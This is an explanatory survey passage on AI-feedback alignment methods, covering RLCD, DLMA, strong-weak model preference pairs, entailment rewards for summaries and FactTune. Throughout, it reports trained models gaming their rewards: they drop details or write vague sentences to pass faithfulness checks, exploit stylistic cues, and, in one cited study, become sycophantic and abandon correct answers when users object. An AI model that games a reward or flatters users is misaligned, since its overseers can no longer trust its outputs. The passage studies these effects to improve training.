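With 7B data, human raters scored context distillation 4.49 on harmlessness and RLCD 4.51, although GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time. In the human raters' judgment, training with a preference model and PPO made replies no less harmful than fine-tuning on the positive answers did. They clearly preferred RLCD on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27) and outlines (5.67 to 3.33).

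Further experiments with 7B data rule out some simpler explanations for RLCD's lead over RLAIF. RLCD uses hard labels and RLAIF soft ones, but switching RLAIF to hard labels did not help, and GPT-4 still preferred RLCD on harmlessness 85.3% of the time. Giving RLAIF the positive prompt for both answers didn't help either (81.2%), so the gain depends on the contrast between the prompts and not on the positive wording alone. Adding worked examples to RLAIF's judging prompt made little difference with 7B data (80.2%) but reversed the result with 30B data, where GPT-4 found RLAIF's replies less harmful 57.9% of the time. That RLAIF policy had learned to answer nearly everything by apologising and asking whether it could ask some questions, even when a user only mentioned a flight they had taken to Atlanta.

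The researchers trained all of these policies briefly, trying 20 to 80 PPO steps of 512 sampled answers each, because performance got somewhat worse with too many steps. For outlines, they stopped both methods at 20 steps, or about 10,000 answers, after seeing problems such as near-identical outputs. They chose the other training settings by the average score from each method's own preference model. That score cannot reveal reward hacking, so the human and GPT-4 ratings were the first independent check.

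### A preference model that barely agreed with people

RLCD's preference model trained on data from a 7B model agreed with human judgments of harmlessness on only 52.4% of 2,000 pairs of replies. The standard error is about 1.1 points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Yet GPT-4 judged the policy trained on this model's scores less harmful than the original LLaMA-7B in 82.8% of comparisons, and people also preferred it, by 5.44 to 3.56.

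The agreement rate gives every pair equal weight, including those in which both replies are about equally harmful. A preference model that got 95% of clear-cut pairs right and chose at random on the rest would score 52.4% if about one pair in 20 were clear-cut. During PPO, the policy samples many replies, and a preference model that reliably gives low scores to open encouragement of harm can improve the policy even if it can't rank two vague replies correctly. Such a preference model would fit RLCD's training data, which contains many obvious contrasts.

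The human labels are also an imperfect standard here. The people who produced them had different instructions from those in RLCD's prompts, and several of those prompts ask for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. A reply that helps with a harmful request can score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues add that the human labels may contain errors or biases.

RLAIF's preference models did worse, agreeing with people on 35.6% of harmlessness pairs when trained on 7B data and 45.7% when trained on 30B data. Random mistakes would not push agreement below 50%, so these models must have learned something contrary to the human labels. The researchers suggest that a small judge asked which reply is "less harmful" may pick the more harmful one because the word "harmful" appears in the question. Even so, the policy trained with 30B data was reasonably good at avoiding harm,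 while the one trained with 7B data was poor. In Google's comparison of human and AI labels, agreement on held-out pairs did not reliably predict which policy was better either.

### When constructing a pair beats judging it

RLCD differs from RLAIF in both the answers in a pair and the source of the label. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had RLAIF's judge relabel them, so any difference between the resulting policies comes from the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels.

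| Task | Pairs and judge from 7B | Pairs and judge from 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

LLaMA-7B could write a better and a worse answer on request much more reliably than it could tell which of the two was better. The 30B judge's labels were about as good as the prompt labels for harmlessness and helpfulness, and clearly better for outlines.

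A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the judge's ability matters so much. Suppose the difference in quality between two answers to the same prompt has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Contrasting prompts shift the mean to 1, so the positive answer is better, and the label taken from the prompt is correct, in 84% of pairs. A judge's estimate of the difference is the true value plus random noise, and the judge picks whichever answer this estimate favors.

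| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Judge on ordinary pairs | Judge on contrasting pairs | Prompt labels on contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 90% | 84% |

Relabelling contrasting pairs with the noisy judge replaces correct labels with wrong ones and lowers accuracy from 84% to 70%. The sharper judge raises accuracy to 90% because it can identify the pairs in which the negative prompt happened to produce the better answer. The experiments with 7B and 30B models follow the same pattern.

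Yang and colleagues analyse a similar model in an appendix. The quality of each answer has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's estimate of it has an error with the same standard deviation. The judge then labels 75% of ordinary pairs correctly, a result between the two rows of the table. On hard pairs, whose true difference is at most 0.2, it is right only 52.8% of the time.

Contrasting prompts produce more accurate labels even on hard pairs. In the researchers' simulation, with a shift of 3 between the prompts, prompt labels are right on 57.4% of these pairs. The accuracy on a pair whose answers differ by $d$ is $\sigma(md)$, where $m$ is the shift, which gives the same 57.4% for $m=3$ and a typical hard difference of 0.1. But the shift also reduces hard pairs from about 11% of all pairs to about 1%, so a preference model trained on such data gets accurate labels but few examples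 of subtle differences. A wider contrast may therefore be better when the judge is weak, while a capable judge can make use of closer pairs.

The labels in the experiments were much less accurate than in these calculations. The researchers trained a separate preference model on human labels and used it to check both methods.

| Pairs | RLAIF labels judged correct | RLCD labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
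| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% |

If the checking model were always right, RLCD's figures would correspond to shifts of only 0.1 to 0.64 standard deviations in the illustration above. The real shifts were probably larger, because the checking model's random errors pull every figure towards 50%. RLAIF's 44% and 46% are below 50%, which random noise can't explain. The theory assumes random noise, so it only partly explains why the judge did badly on harmlessness.

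### Scoring the pair with the same two prompts

RLCD treats every pair alike, even when the model ignored the negative prompt and wrote a good answer. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, kept the contrasting prompts and added a score for each pair. Their method, DLMA, calculates how much more likely each answer is after the positive prompt than after the negative one, and takes the difference:

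$$R(x,y_1,y_2)=\log\frac{p_+(y_1)}{p_-(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_+(y_2)}{p_-(y_2)}$$

Here $y_1$ is the answer to the positive prompt and $y_2$ the answer to the negative one. If $y_1$ is 20 times as likely after the positive prompt as after the negative one, and $y_2$ is half as likely, $R$ is about 3.7. RLCD's preference model has to estimate this quantity from examples, but DLMA computes it directly from the language model's probabilities. The language model doesn't have to judge which answer is better, which small models do badly.

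DLMA then trains the policy with a version of DPO that subtracts a margin inside the sigmoid of the loss. The margin is $R$, restricted to a fixed range and multiplied by a constant. At the start of training, a pair with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.5, as in ordinary DPO. A margin of 2 raises the weight to 0.88, and a margin of −2, if the range allows it, lowers it to 0.12. The score therefore changes only how strongly training favours the answer that the prompt marked as preferred.

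Liu and colleagues tested DLMA on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to compare answers. On a set of safety prompts, the 7B version beat RLCD in 43% of comparisons and lost 25%, with the rest ties. The full method won 30% and lost 17% against a version without the score, and won 53% and lost 24% against a version that sampled both answers from the same prompt. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the contrasting pairs rather than the score. Against DPO on human labels, DLMA won 45% and lost 34%, although GPT-4 was the only judge in that comparison.

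The negative answer only has to be worse than the positive one and doesn't have to be dangerous. This matters for models that have had safety training and may refuse to write anything harmful. Liu and colleagues argue that such models can still benefit from the method.

### A stronger and a weaker model instead of two prompts

The contrast can also come from two models instead of two prompts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompt to a small model and an even smaller one from the same family, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. They then used DPO on these pairs to train a third model that was already at least roughly as good as the better of the two. They hypothesize that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a model even when neither answer is good enough to imitate.

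A simple experiment shows the effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1. The model had learned the direction in which the paired answers differed, and it went much further in that direction than any answer in the data.

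In their main test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it on answers from a 3B Qwen 2.5 model, which averaged 57.5, paired with answers from the 1.5B model in the same family, raised its average to 63.4. Training on the Tülu developers' own preference data gave 63.0. The developers had used much larger models to write the answers and GPT-4o to judge them at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. Training still raised the average by 2.1 points when the stronger source was a 1.5B model that scored 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

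GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better in 80.5% of the pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9. The size of the quality gap between the two answers mattered more. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, both with a 72B model as the stronger source and a 14B or 32B model as the weaker one, made the policy worse than no training. The researchers suspect that DPO can make good behaviour less likely when both answers are far better than the policy's own.

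They also prove a version of the claim for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. A student with parameters $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. Examples on which the teachers agree cancel out, and the remaining ones move the student, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

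The stronger teacher points closer to the correct classifier, so this difference has a component in the right direction even if both teachers are worse than the student. It also has a component from the teachers' errors, which does harm if it lines up with the student's errors. That rarely happens when there are many parameters and the errors point in random directions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover errors that are shared and not random, which models from the same family may well have.

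Developers of open models soon adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes combining these strong–weak pairs with pairs judged by GPT. The developers had first tried using better models to write the answers in their judged data, but this brought no gain, probably because all the answers were now so good that they differed too little. They found that judged pairs and strong–weak pairs improved different skills and worked best together.

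### What else differs between two models

Two models differ in much more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how such differences give away the label. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the stronger model's answers and $p_r$ of the weaker model's. If the two models write independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

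$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left|p_c-p_r\right|$$

If 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's contain lists, the accuracy is 75%, regardless of the number of pairs. The same formula applies to RLCD's two prompts and gives a precise reason for its second rule. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If one model uses more lists in mathematics and the other in programming, the differences may cancel overall, but a policy can still exploit each one on the relevant prompts.

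In their data, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a dataset where many writers produced the answers and a language model judged them, the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. Pairs from the Olmo 2 family had almost no length bias, but a classifier that saw only formatting could still tell preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. For another pair of models, the classifier separated them perfectly.

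Curci and colleagues then trained seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and got much worse results than Geng and colleagues had. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judged data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while strong–weak pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average across several model pairs. The policies learned to separate the strong–weak pairs more accurately than the judged ones, but without a matching improvement on the benchmarks. This is consistent with the policies having learned to recognise which model wrote each response. The researchers did not test this directly by removing the stylistic differences, but they did try drawing the pairs from nine models. That raised the average score for three of the four policies they tested, though the scores remained well below those with judged data.

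The two studies used different policies, model pairs and benchmarks, so the conflict between them is unresolved. A judge doesn't remove every superficial difference either. *Olmo 3* reports a length bias in both its judged pairs and its strong–weak pairs.

A policy can also pick up habits that don't show in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then objected to the answers with replies such as "That's wrong! Try again." The 7B version of Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

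In half of the main DPO data (125,000 pairs), Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller model. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Training only on the judged half caused less than half of the increase seen with the full dataset.

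The pairs contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn conversation, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it. Across 15 pairings of teacher models, the ratio of the two teachers' rates of the behaviour predicted the student's rate fairly well ($R^2=0.76$). Blank and colleagues explain this with the same kind of formula that describes RLCD. The reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under one model to its probability under the other. Any consistent difference between the models can therefore become part of the reward, even one that no reader would notice in a single pair.

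RLCD's two answers come from the same model, which might limit the transfer of unrelated habits, but its experiments did not measure this. They also included no trained policy larger than 7B. Liu and colleagues went up to 13B, and the three studies of strong–weak pairs stopped at 8B. Yang and colleagues expected larger models to need a weaker contrast between the prompts, so that the pairs would not become too easy, but they used the same prompts for 7B and 30B. They also suggested, but did not test, mixing prompt labels with a judge's labels at larger sizes.

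## Textual entailment as a reward for faithful summaries

Unlike most chatbot replies, a summary can be checked against a source, the article it summarises. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used this to build a reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, with a method called RLEF. A classifier estimates how likely it is that the article supports everything in the summary, so reinforcement learning needs no human labels or reference summaries.

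The main tests of this reward used XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Journalists often put facts in that sentence that they don't repeat later. Earlier work found that the remaining text supports only 20% of these summaries, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details.

### From a verdict to a reward

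The classifier is an 11-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on a public dataset of textual entailment. It outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if not, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "1". The reward is 0 when that probability is 1, −0.69 when it is 0.5, and −4.6 when it is 0.01. Because the classifier needs a complete sentence, the policy receives this reward only at the token that ends the summary. The training algorithm, a relative of PPO, has to determine which words caused a low score.

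The reference model for the KL penalty is the supervised summariser. Added up over a whole summary, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The researchers trained one version with a weak penalty ($\alpha=0.1$) and one with a stronger penalty ($\alpha=0.2$), which also sampled more conservatively during training. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives the usual objective with $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so the best policy takes a simple form:

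$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 with the weak penalty and 4 with the stronger one.

In one of the paper's examples, the supervised model wrote that operating profits had fallen for the second year in a row, but the article mentioned only a recent decline and a warning issued the year before. The table compares that summary with two alternatives, using invented probabilities. The last column shows how much the best policy with the weak penalty raises each summary's probability relative to the first summary's.

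| Summary | P(entailed) | Log-probability | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits fell for the second year in a row | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1 |
| Profits fell | 0.90 | −0.11 | 757,000 |
| The company published its results | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1,780,000 |

Removing the unsupported phrase brings an enormous gain. Switching to the vague third sentence adds only a further factor of 2.4, so the best policy still prefers "profits fell" if the supervised model wrote it more than 2.4 times as often as the vague one. The classifier doesn't reward informativeness, so any preference for the more useful sentence has to come from the reference model.

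### Results on XSum

For 100 test articles, three raters read each summary and answered yes-or-no questions, with instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation. Attribution means the article supports everything in the summary, salience means the summary captures the main idea, and conciseness means it contains only necessary details. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between the summary and the BBC's opening sentence. All the models in the table have 11 billion parameters.

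| Summaries from | Judged entailed | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness | ROUGE-1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| RLEF, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| RLEF, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |
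| BBC opening sentences | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – | – |

With the weak penalty, the classifier's score rose by 31 points and the raters' attribution score by 29, so the measured improvement was largely real. But the classifier now flagged only 5% of summaries, while the raters still rejected 43%. The reward could therefore provide almost no further training signal, although many errors remained. Another automatic measure, which compares answers to questions drawn from the summary and the article, rose from 41.1 to 54.8.

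The drop in ROUGE is weak evidence of harm, because raters found the opening sentences less faithful than any model's output in the table. The policy also did not simply copy the article, since a measure of the length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

The filtered model uses the same classifier without reinforcement learning. Roit and colleagues removed every training summary that the classifier did not judge entailed, which left 60% of the data, and trained a supervised model on the rest. Attribution rose by 4 points, less than the published margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. By a rough calculation, if raters would accept about 24% of the original summaries and all of those passed the filter, they would make up only 39% of the remaining data. A model that imitates such data is unlikely to do much better, which may explain the small gain. RLEF can do better because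 it scores the summaries that the policy itself writes.

The comparison with human feedback is less convincing. The researchers trained RLEF on Reddit posts and compared it with an earlier model that others had trained on human comparisons of summaries. The classifier judged 99.4% of RLEF's summaries entailed, compared with 94.6% for the human-feedback model and 94.1% for the supervised model. On news articles, which neither RLEF nor the human-feedback model had trained on, RLEF scored 95.0% and the human-feedback model 91.5%. But the same classifier had provided RLEF's reward, and no human raters judged the summaries. The human-feedback model also wrote longer Reddit summaries (37 words compared with 27), and its training had rewarded overall quality, not only consistency.

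### Omission as a route to consistency

To see what the policy had learned, the researchers tracked its summaries of 200 articles during training with the stronger penalty. They picked 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between two checkpoints, usually from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. One summary first reported that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and later only that they had been arrested. In 13 cases, the policy had used broader wording, for example saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than landed in Florida. It had changed the main claim in 16 cases and replaced one detail with another in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

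For XSum, leaving things out is often an improvement, because the supervised model had learned to include too much. But raters weren't asked whether a useful secondary detail was missing, so the ratings don't measure what readers lost. A summary that omits the suspicion of manslaughter can still capture the main idea, and it is more concise. The analysis of the 60 cases covers only the stronger penalty. In a wider set of runs, summaries became shorter as the penalty weakened, which the researchers attribute to the policy learning to mention fewer details.

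With the same settings as the larger models, the 220-million-parameter policy collapsed into writing summaries about half as long as the reference summaries, while its entailment score rose. Policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed their average length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons. A larger policy may be better at meeting several demands at once, in this case being consistent and still writing a proper summary. The reference model is also as large as the policy, and a larger one may be better at giving uninformative summaries a low probability. If a small reference model gives a truncated sentence almost the same probability as a full one, the KL penalty does little to discourage it. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

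### Errors that the classifier cannot see

A majority of raters found 39 of the 100 summaries from the weak-penalty policy unfaithful. In 28 of these, the fault was a local hallucination, usually a name, number, place or role that the article didn't contain. One article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on world knowledge instead of on the article alone.

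Training cannot remove such an error, even with more steps or a larger policy. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.95 to the summary with the job title and to the same summary without it. The best policy weights both by $0.95^9$, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the supervised model. Dropping the title more often would increase the KL penalty without increasing the reward.

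O'Malley had been an ambassador, but the summary still counts as an error because faithfulness to a source is different from truth. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader can't infer from it. It found hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also erroneous. On data like this, a reward for faithfulness mostly removes false statements, along with a few true ones. A reward can also target truth instead. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) separates true additions from false ones and describes a summariser trained with a reward for factuality. A program that checks claims against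 Wikipedia would also not penalise a correct job title.

Faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy conflict when the source is wrong. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory. Its accuracy was 47.5% when it had to answer from passages that contradicted the facts. A model that knows more has more opportunities to override the source text, whether it is the policy writing the summary or the classifier scoring it.

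### What replaced the entailment classifier

Some recent work still uses a small classifier. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies one called HHEM-2.1 to each sentence of a model's reasoning and gives +1 if the context supports the sentence and −1 if not. The policy learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the method also penalizes those. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses a general language model instead of a classifier. It prompts the model to judge whether the context supports the answer, regardless of whether the answer seems right, and uses the probability of "YES" as the reward.

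Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to judge answers about long web texts. The judge checks each claim in the answer. Its instructions are to ignore its own knowledge and to treat a claim as unsupported unless it can quote a passage that proves it. These instructions target the kind of error that RLEF's classifier missed. The answer earns 1 point if every claim passes and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 points for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for saying too little.

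On a benchmark of questions about supplied documents, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers without an unsupported claim rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. These counts and the reported accuracy per claim imply that unsupported claims fell from about 1.4 to 0.3 per answer and supported ones from about 7.1 to 3.9, a loss of roughly three supported claims for each unsupported one removed.

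The all-or-nothing rule encourages answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with eight claims earns the point 66% of the time and one with four claims 81% of the time. Even if the shorter answer loses 0.1 for its lack of detail, its expected reward is still higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.66. When Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the number of claims directly, answers became longer but less accurate.

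Omission becomes costly if the reward also counts what the answer left out. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Before training, GPT-4o extracts a list of claims from each conversation. The reward is ten times the harmonic mean of the note's factual precision and its recall, which is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains:

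$$r=10\times\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A note with perfect precision that covers only 30% of the conversation scores 4.6 points, while one with 90% precision and 70% recall scores 7.9. After training, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%, as measured by the same program that computed the reward. GPT-5, which was not used in training, chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity but rated them almost the same as the original model's for factuality. Recall suits a clinical note, which should record nearly everything relevant. A one-sentence news summary has to leave out most of the article, so measuring its recall would require a list of the claims that matter.

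In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a replacement specifically for this job. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B to mark unsupported passages in answers, with human annotations as the answer key. The resulting reward model gives 1 point to an answer in which it marks nothing and otherwise subtracts the marked share of the text. Training a policy on this reward alone cut the share of news summaries judged to contain hallucinations from 7.3% to 0.7%, but it also made answers shorter and lowered the score on a set of difficult general prompts from 11.2% to 5.3%. The full method adds a reward for good writing, which an answer can earn only if the reward model marks nothing in it, and gradually shifts the training data from creative writing to tasks with a source. In a single run, this version had a hallucination rate of 1.1% and scored 12.4% on the general prompts.

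Yu and colleagues warn that the same model provided the reward and measured these hallucination rates. On a separate set of human-labeled summaries, it flagged only 61% of those with unsupported text, although 81% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o flagged 86%, but only half of its flags were correct. The trained model therefore penalizes fewer faithful summaries by mistake than GPT-4o would, but it misses a larger share of real errors, and the reported 1.1% cannot include those errors.

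## Ranking answers by fact-checking and by model confidence

A summary can be checked against the article it summarizes, but most factual prompts, such as "Write a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma", come with no source text. Tian and colleagues compared two other sources of evidence, an encyclopedia and a language model's own answers to the same question asked 20 times. They used each source to rank sampled answers, then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on the rankings with DPO. They call the fact-checking version FactTune-FS, after FactScore, and the model-confidence version FactTune-MC.

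### Scoring a three-claim biography

In both versions, GPT-3.5 extracts the atomic claims. FactTune-FS uses a small fine-tuned Llama model to check a biography's claims against Wikipedia, then scores the biography by its factual precision.

For FactTune-MC, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, which needs to be specific. A model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could answer "basketball", and so look unsure about his instrument only because the question is vague. "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". The biography's score is the share of answers in the largest group, averaged over the claims.

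In the paper's example biography, Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and plays the flute. In fact, he was born there in 1955 and plays the cello. The answer counts below are invented.

| Claim | Supported by Wikipedia | Largest group of answers | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1951 | No (0) | "1955", 9 of 20 | 0.45 |
| Born in Paris | Yes (1) | "Paris", 15 of 20 | 0.75 |
| Plays the flute | No (0) | "The cello", 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
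| Average | 0.33 | | 0.72 |

The claim about the flute is false but gets the highest confidence score of the three. The score measures how much the 20 answers agree with one another, not whether they agree with the claim. Methods that reward a whole answer for matching a majority vote do check for a match. A biography with the right year and instrument would lead to the same three questions, so its confidence score would also be 0.72, but its fact-checking score would be 1 instead of 0.33.

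The confidence score can still indicate how likely a claim is to be true, because here the same model writes the biographies and answers the questions. Suppose a claim in a biography is another random draw from the model's answers, and a group of answers with share $p_i$ is correct with probability $p_i$. The claim is then true with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is about 90% when the largest share is 0.95 and between 20% and 42% when it is 0.45. A high score therefore suggests a subject on which the model seldom makes mistakes, but it can't be used to identify individual mistakes.

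Omissions also affect the two scores differently. If the correct biography leaves out the birth year, its fact-checking score stays at 1, but its confidence score rises from 0.72 to 0.85. FactTune-MC therefore teaches the policy to avoid subjects the model is unsure about, including those it would have gotten right.

To build the training data, Tian and colleagues compared every pair of answers to a prompt and marked the one with the higher average as preferred. With $m$ prompts, $n$ answers to each and $k$ ties, this gives

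$$m\binom{n}{2}-k$$

preference pairs. Ten biographies each of 296 people yield at most 13,320 pairs. Any difference in score decides a pair, however small. A share of 0.7 estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.10, so the average over 15 such claims has one of about 0.026. When two biographies differ by only 0.03, sampling noise could easily have decided which one training prefers.

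### Results for biographies and medical questions

The biographies covered 355 well-known people, 59 of them reserved for testing. A second dataset covered 200 common medical conditions, 50 of them reserved for testing, with six questions per condition and six answers per question. Llama-1-7B wrote the training answers for both. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2-7B, as counted by FactScore. "Chat" is Meta's RLHF version of the model.

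| Model | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |

Both methods removed about three false claims per biography. FactTune-FS also added nearly five correct ones, even though its score is an average and does not reward making more claims. FactTune-MC lost about one correct claim, which is consistent with its tendency to favor safe subjects. The loss was larger for Llama-1, where correct claims per biography fell from 13.78 to 10.59 and incorrect ones from 12.16 to 2.94. On medical questions, FactTune-MC barely helped Llama-1: correct and incorrect claims both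 increased, and the share that were correct rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%.

The trained models also wrote plainer sentences with less storytelling, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. For Llama-1, GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS less conversational than the supervised model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons.

Tian and colleagues used FactScore both to provide the reward for FactTune-FS and to measure its results, so the policy might have learned to score higher on FactScore without becoming more accurate. They therefore hired people to check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia.

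| Answers | Checked by | Supervised fine-tuning | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | FactScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical | People | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical | FactScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

On biographies, FactScore was about eight points too high both before and after training, so its estimate of the gain was about right. On medical questions, it showed a gain of 27 points, while people found a gain of 18. So the gains did not come only from the policy exploiting the checker's errors. People did not check FactTune-MC, but its FactScore results are easier to trust than those of FactTune-FS because its reward did not use FactScore.

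Another test compared two ways of grouping answers in FactTune-MC, using 12 samples per question. Grouping by matching words led to biographies with 84.0% of claims correct, compared with 79.4% when GPT-3.5 decided which answers meant the same thing. This surprised the researchers, because GPT-3.5 can recognise that "the cello" and "he is a cellist" are equivalent. They suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, whereas GPT-3.5 errs in both. A consistent error would not change which of two answers ranks higher, and the preference data contains only that ranking. Replacing the questions with a method that needs less computation, which resampled only the names and dates in the original text, reduced the share of correct claims to 69.3%.

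### When confidence stops tracking truth

For FactTune-MC, good calibration would mean that when the largest group holds 70% of the sampled answers, giving a score of 0.7, its answer is right about 70% of the time. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten of the most common answers that score 0.9 would be wrong, and the score can't show which. A model that was 60% confident in every claim and right 60% of the time would also be calibrated, but its scores would give no reason to prefer one biography to another.

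Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this measure of confidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share with how often that group was right. They ran more than 650 of these tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Base models, which have had only pre-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones.

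Their explanation starts from the pre-training loss. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from its most likely answers would reduce its loss, so pre-training should already have made that change if it was easy to learn. The change is easy to learn when the model can predict how its answers will be distributed, but hard when the answer depends on a long calculation. Base models were indeed poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step about mathematics.

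DPO and reinforcement learning optimise a different objective, so the argument does not apply to them. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Chat models tended to be overconfident.
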